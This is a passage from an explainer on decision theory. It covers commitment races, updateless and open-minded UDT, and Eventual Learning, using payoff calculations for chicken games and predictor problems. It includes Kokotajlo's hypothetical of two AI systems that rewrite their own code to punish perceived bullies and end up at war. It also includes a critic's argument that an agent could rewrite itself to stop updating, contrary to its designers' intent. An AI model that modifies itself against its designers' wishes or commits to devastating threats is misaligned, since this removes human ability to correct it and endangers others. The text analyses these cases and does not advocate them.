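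The worst outcome occurs when both commit without knowing about each other. Suppose both drivers have Alice's payoffs, and that if neither commits, they toss a coin to decide who swerves, which is worth −0.5 to each on average. A driver who waits will notice any commitment by the other and swerve. If *q* is the probability that the other driver commits early, the options are worth:

committing: −10*q*

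waiting: *q* × (−1) + (1 − *q*) × (−0.5) = −0.5 − 0.5*q*

Committing is better if *q* is below 1/19, or about 5%. Two drivers who each think the other is very unlikely to commit will therefore both commit, and crash. With a little more thought, each might have realized that the other was reasoning the same way, but a driver who fears losing the race has a motive not to think further.

Kokotajlo's own example involves two AI systems that think briefly about these races and then rewrite themselves to resist bullies and punish them heavily. They use different theories of fair bargaining, so a request that seems reasonable to one seems like bullying to the other. They meet many years later and go to war. He expects readers to object that such capable systems would not be so foolish. He answers that they face pressure to commit early, when they may not yet be wise in the relevant ways. Others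 may object that people seldom carry out devastating threats. One of his replies is that a person can't take on a lifelong commitment at will, whereas a program might do so by altering its code.

He also points out that becoming updateless is like making many commitments at once. When he first heard of the idea, he resolved to be updateless from then on, and he is now glad that he could not bind himself to it. He isn't certain that commitment races are a serious problem, but thinks they might be.

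Macé and colleagues developed open-minded updatelessness with these races in mind. An agent that commits early to keep up with its rivals can still correct its policy when it thinks of something important. However, the correction is only as good as the revised prior. A driver who had already considered early commitment, but set *q* at 1% instead of 20%, would have no new possibility to discover before the crash.

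### The cost of not learning

Martín Soto describes a more general trade-off in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*. An agent that lets its actions depend on a fact can respond well to its situation, but other agents may be able to exploit that dependence. If it ignores the fact, it keeps its bargaining power and can coordinate with the selves it would have been had the fact been different, but it may act on a poor understanding of the world.

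Yudkowsky replied that updatelessness is not a refusal to learn. Soto agrees, but he is concerned with the earlier decision about which facts the agent's acts may depend on. The agent has to make that decision using its prior, and agents with different priors will make it differently. In the race above, a driver who starts with a *q* of 1% commits to ignoring the other driver's choice, while one who starts with 20% waits and responds to it.

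One reader suggested a fixed rule that agents update on their own calculations but not on their observations. Nobody would then lose by thinking clearly, and the reader hoped that this would limit commitment races. Such an agent would refuse to pay when the predictor uses a digit of pi that the agent has calculated, a loss the reader was willing to accept. Soto doubts that calculation and observation can be sharply distinguished. He also sees no guarantee that rivals would follow the rule when they could gain by ignoring a calculation's result.

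Another suggestion was to make bullying unprofitable. An agent that discovers its rival has committed to daring could dare back just often enough that the rival would have done better to agree to something fairer. With the payoffs above, if the agent dares back with probability *r*, a committed rival expects −10*r*, compared with −0.5 from the coin toss, so the rival would do better to accept the coin toss if *r* is above 5%. At 5%, the agent expects 0.95 × (−1) + 0.05 × (−10) = −1.45 against a rival who has committed regardless, instead of the −1 it would get by swerving. Soto asks why it should accept that extra loss once it knows the rival has committed. The rival might also have its own idea of what is fair and punish agents who depart from it.

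Another reader doubted that updateless agents could race, because by calculating they only discover what they were always going to do. Soto replied that neither agent knows the result in advance. While still unsure, an agent can believe that its own aggression makes the other more likely to yield, and may stop thinking early for that reason.

Soto says that open-mindedness does not change the trade-off and helps only in choosing which partial commitments look safest. A defender of the proposal argues that if the agent knows a specific reason why staying open-minded would hurt it, the revised prior takes that reason into account, and closing its mind may be the best policy under that prior. If the agent knows of no such reason, the defender argues, it would be arbitrary to assume that open-mindedness does more harm than good. Soto thinks that no rule can work for every possible prior, but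 he allows that agents in the actual world might find that most thinking is safe for practical purposes.

### Paying for the same toss every week

Demski wants agents to learn about familiar possibilities as well as new ones. His *In defense of open minded UDT* describes a coin that is tossed once, with heads and tails arranged as in the earlier problems. It lands heads, and a predictor asks the agent for $100 every week, forever. Had it landed tails, the predictor would have paid the agent $10,000 in every week for which it predicted that the agent would have paid after heads.

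The policy of paying in any given week is worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950 under the prior, so UDT keeps paying. After 100 weeks, the agent has paid $10,000 for the sake of a result that never happened. Demski suspects that many people who would pay in the first week will feel foolish by then, and more so if the predictor uses a digit of pi instead of a coin.

Some of Demski's readers did not feel this unease. One said the case resembles a single mugging paid in instalments, so someone who would agree to the whole sum has no new reason to stop paying. Demski conceded that the example mainly persuades people who already agree with him, and said another of his examples works better.

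In that example, the agent's prior gives a 50% probability to living in Lizard World, where lizards reward anyone whose policy is to act as an updateful theory recommends, including on Earth. The agent is on Earth, where a predictor asks it once for $100 after a coin lands heads. A policy of paying is worth $4,950 on Earth, so refusing is the better policy if the lizards' reward is worth more than that. In that case UDT refuses, even though the agent can see that there are no lizards. The lizards can influence the agent forever, like the imaginary god who rewards people for leaving money in the street.

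His remedy, *Eventual Learning*, is to update the agent's prior with a delay. Let P*ₜ* be the beliefs the agent would have in week *t* if it had updated on everything. In week *t*, the agent applies UDT with P*f*₍*ₜ*₎ as its prior, where *f*(*t*) can lag behind *t* but must grow without limit.

Suppose *f*(*t*) is *t*/10, rounded down. For the first nine weeks, the agent uses its original prior and pays the predictor a total of $900. In week 10, it starts using its beliefs from week 1, which include the result of the toss, and it stops paying. If the predictor tossed a new coin every week, these older beliefs would never include the latest result, so the agent could keep paying after every toss that landed heads. An agent with no lag would be fully updateful.

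This goes further than what Macé and colleagues propose. Their agent knew from the first week that the coin could have landed tails, so its awareness doesn't grow and nothing prompts it to revise its prior. It would pay forever. It could escape the lizards only by deciding that it should never have given them a probability of 50%.

Demski does not insist that Eventual Learning is a requirement of rationality, and he considers an objection from an imaginary critic. The critic points out that an agent that will later update has a reason to rewrite itself beforehand so that it won't, because paying every week is better by its original prior than stopping after nine. Demski answers that the critic takes the original prior for granted. Suppose the designers of an AI system have narrowed their own prior to two candidates, and the system will be able to work out which is correct. They would want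 it to find out and use the correct one, especially if the other would lead to disaster. Demski thinks people are in a similar position, because they are still working out which prior to endorse.

The forum user cousin_it doubted that this requires anything beyond ordinary UDT, since the best policy can already be to find out and then act accordingly. Demski agreed that this is often so, but gave an example where it is not. An agent thinks rainbows and puppies are equally likely to be what is really valuable, and it will find out which before it makes either. Filling its world with rainbows is worth 100 if rainbows are valuable, and filling it with puppies is worth 90 if puppies are. Making the wrong thing is worth nothing.

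He then supposes that each hypothesis also counts what the agent would have made in the world where the other hypothesis is true. He calls hypotheses of this sort "nosy neighbors". The expected values are:

| Policy | Each hypothesis counts only its own world | Each hypothesis counts both worlds |
|---|---|---|
| Make whichever proves valuable | 95 | 95 |
| Always make rainbows | 50 | 100 |
| Always make puppies | 45 | 90 |
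| Make whichever proves worthless | 0 | 95 |

In the right-hand column, the best policy is to make rainbows even after the agent discovers that puppies are what matters. Demski argues that a broad prior will contain a lot of nonsense, which is hard to remove without learning, not that nosy hypotheses are reasonable.

He also sketches a compromise based on bargaining. Suppose the agent has $500 and the predictor will ask only five times. If the agent would pay *n* times, it ends up with $500 − $100*n* after heads and $500 + $10,000*n* after tails. Demski has the two possible selves choose the *n* that maximizes the product of these amounts. They choose two payments, which leave $300 after heads and $20,500 after tails. This result depends on his assumption that both selves would have nothing if they failed to agree. If each would instead keep the original $500, the self that sees heads would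 refuse even one payment, as it does under Geometric UDT.

In the discussion of his essay, one reader objected that Demski wanted the benefits of both updating on a fact and not updating on it, when an agent can only do one or the other. Demski replied that over a series of requests an agent can get some of both by paying a few times and then stopping. The reader accepted this for a series but not for any single decision. An agent that faces only one request after one toss still has to pay or refuse.
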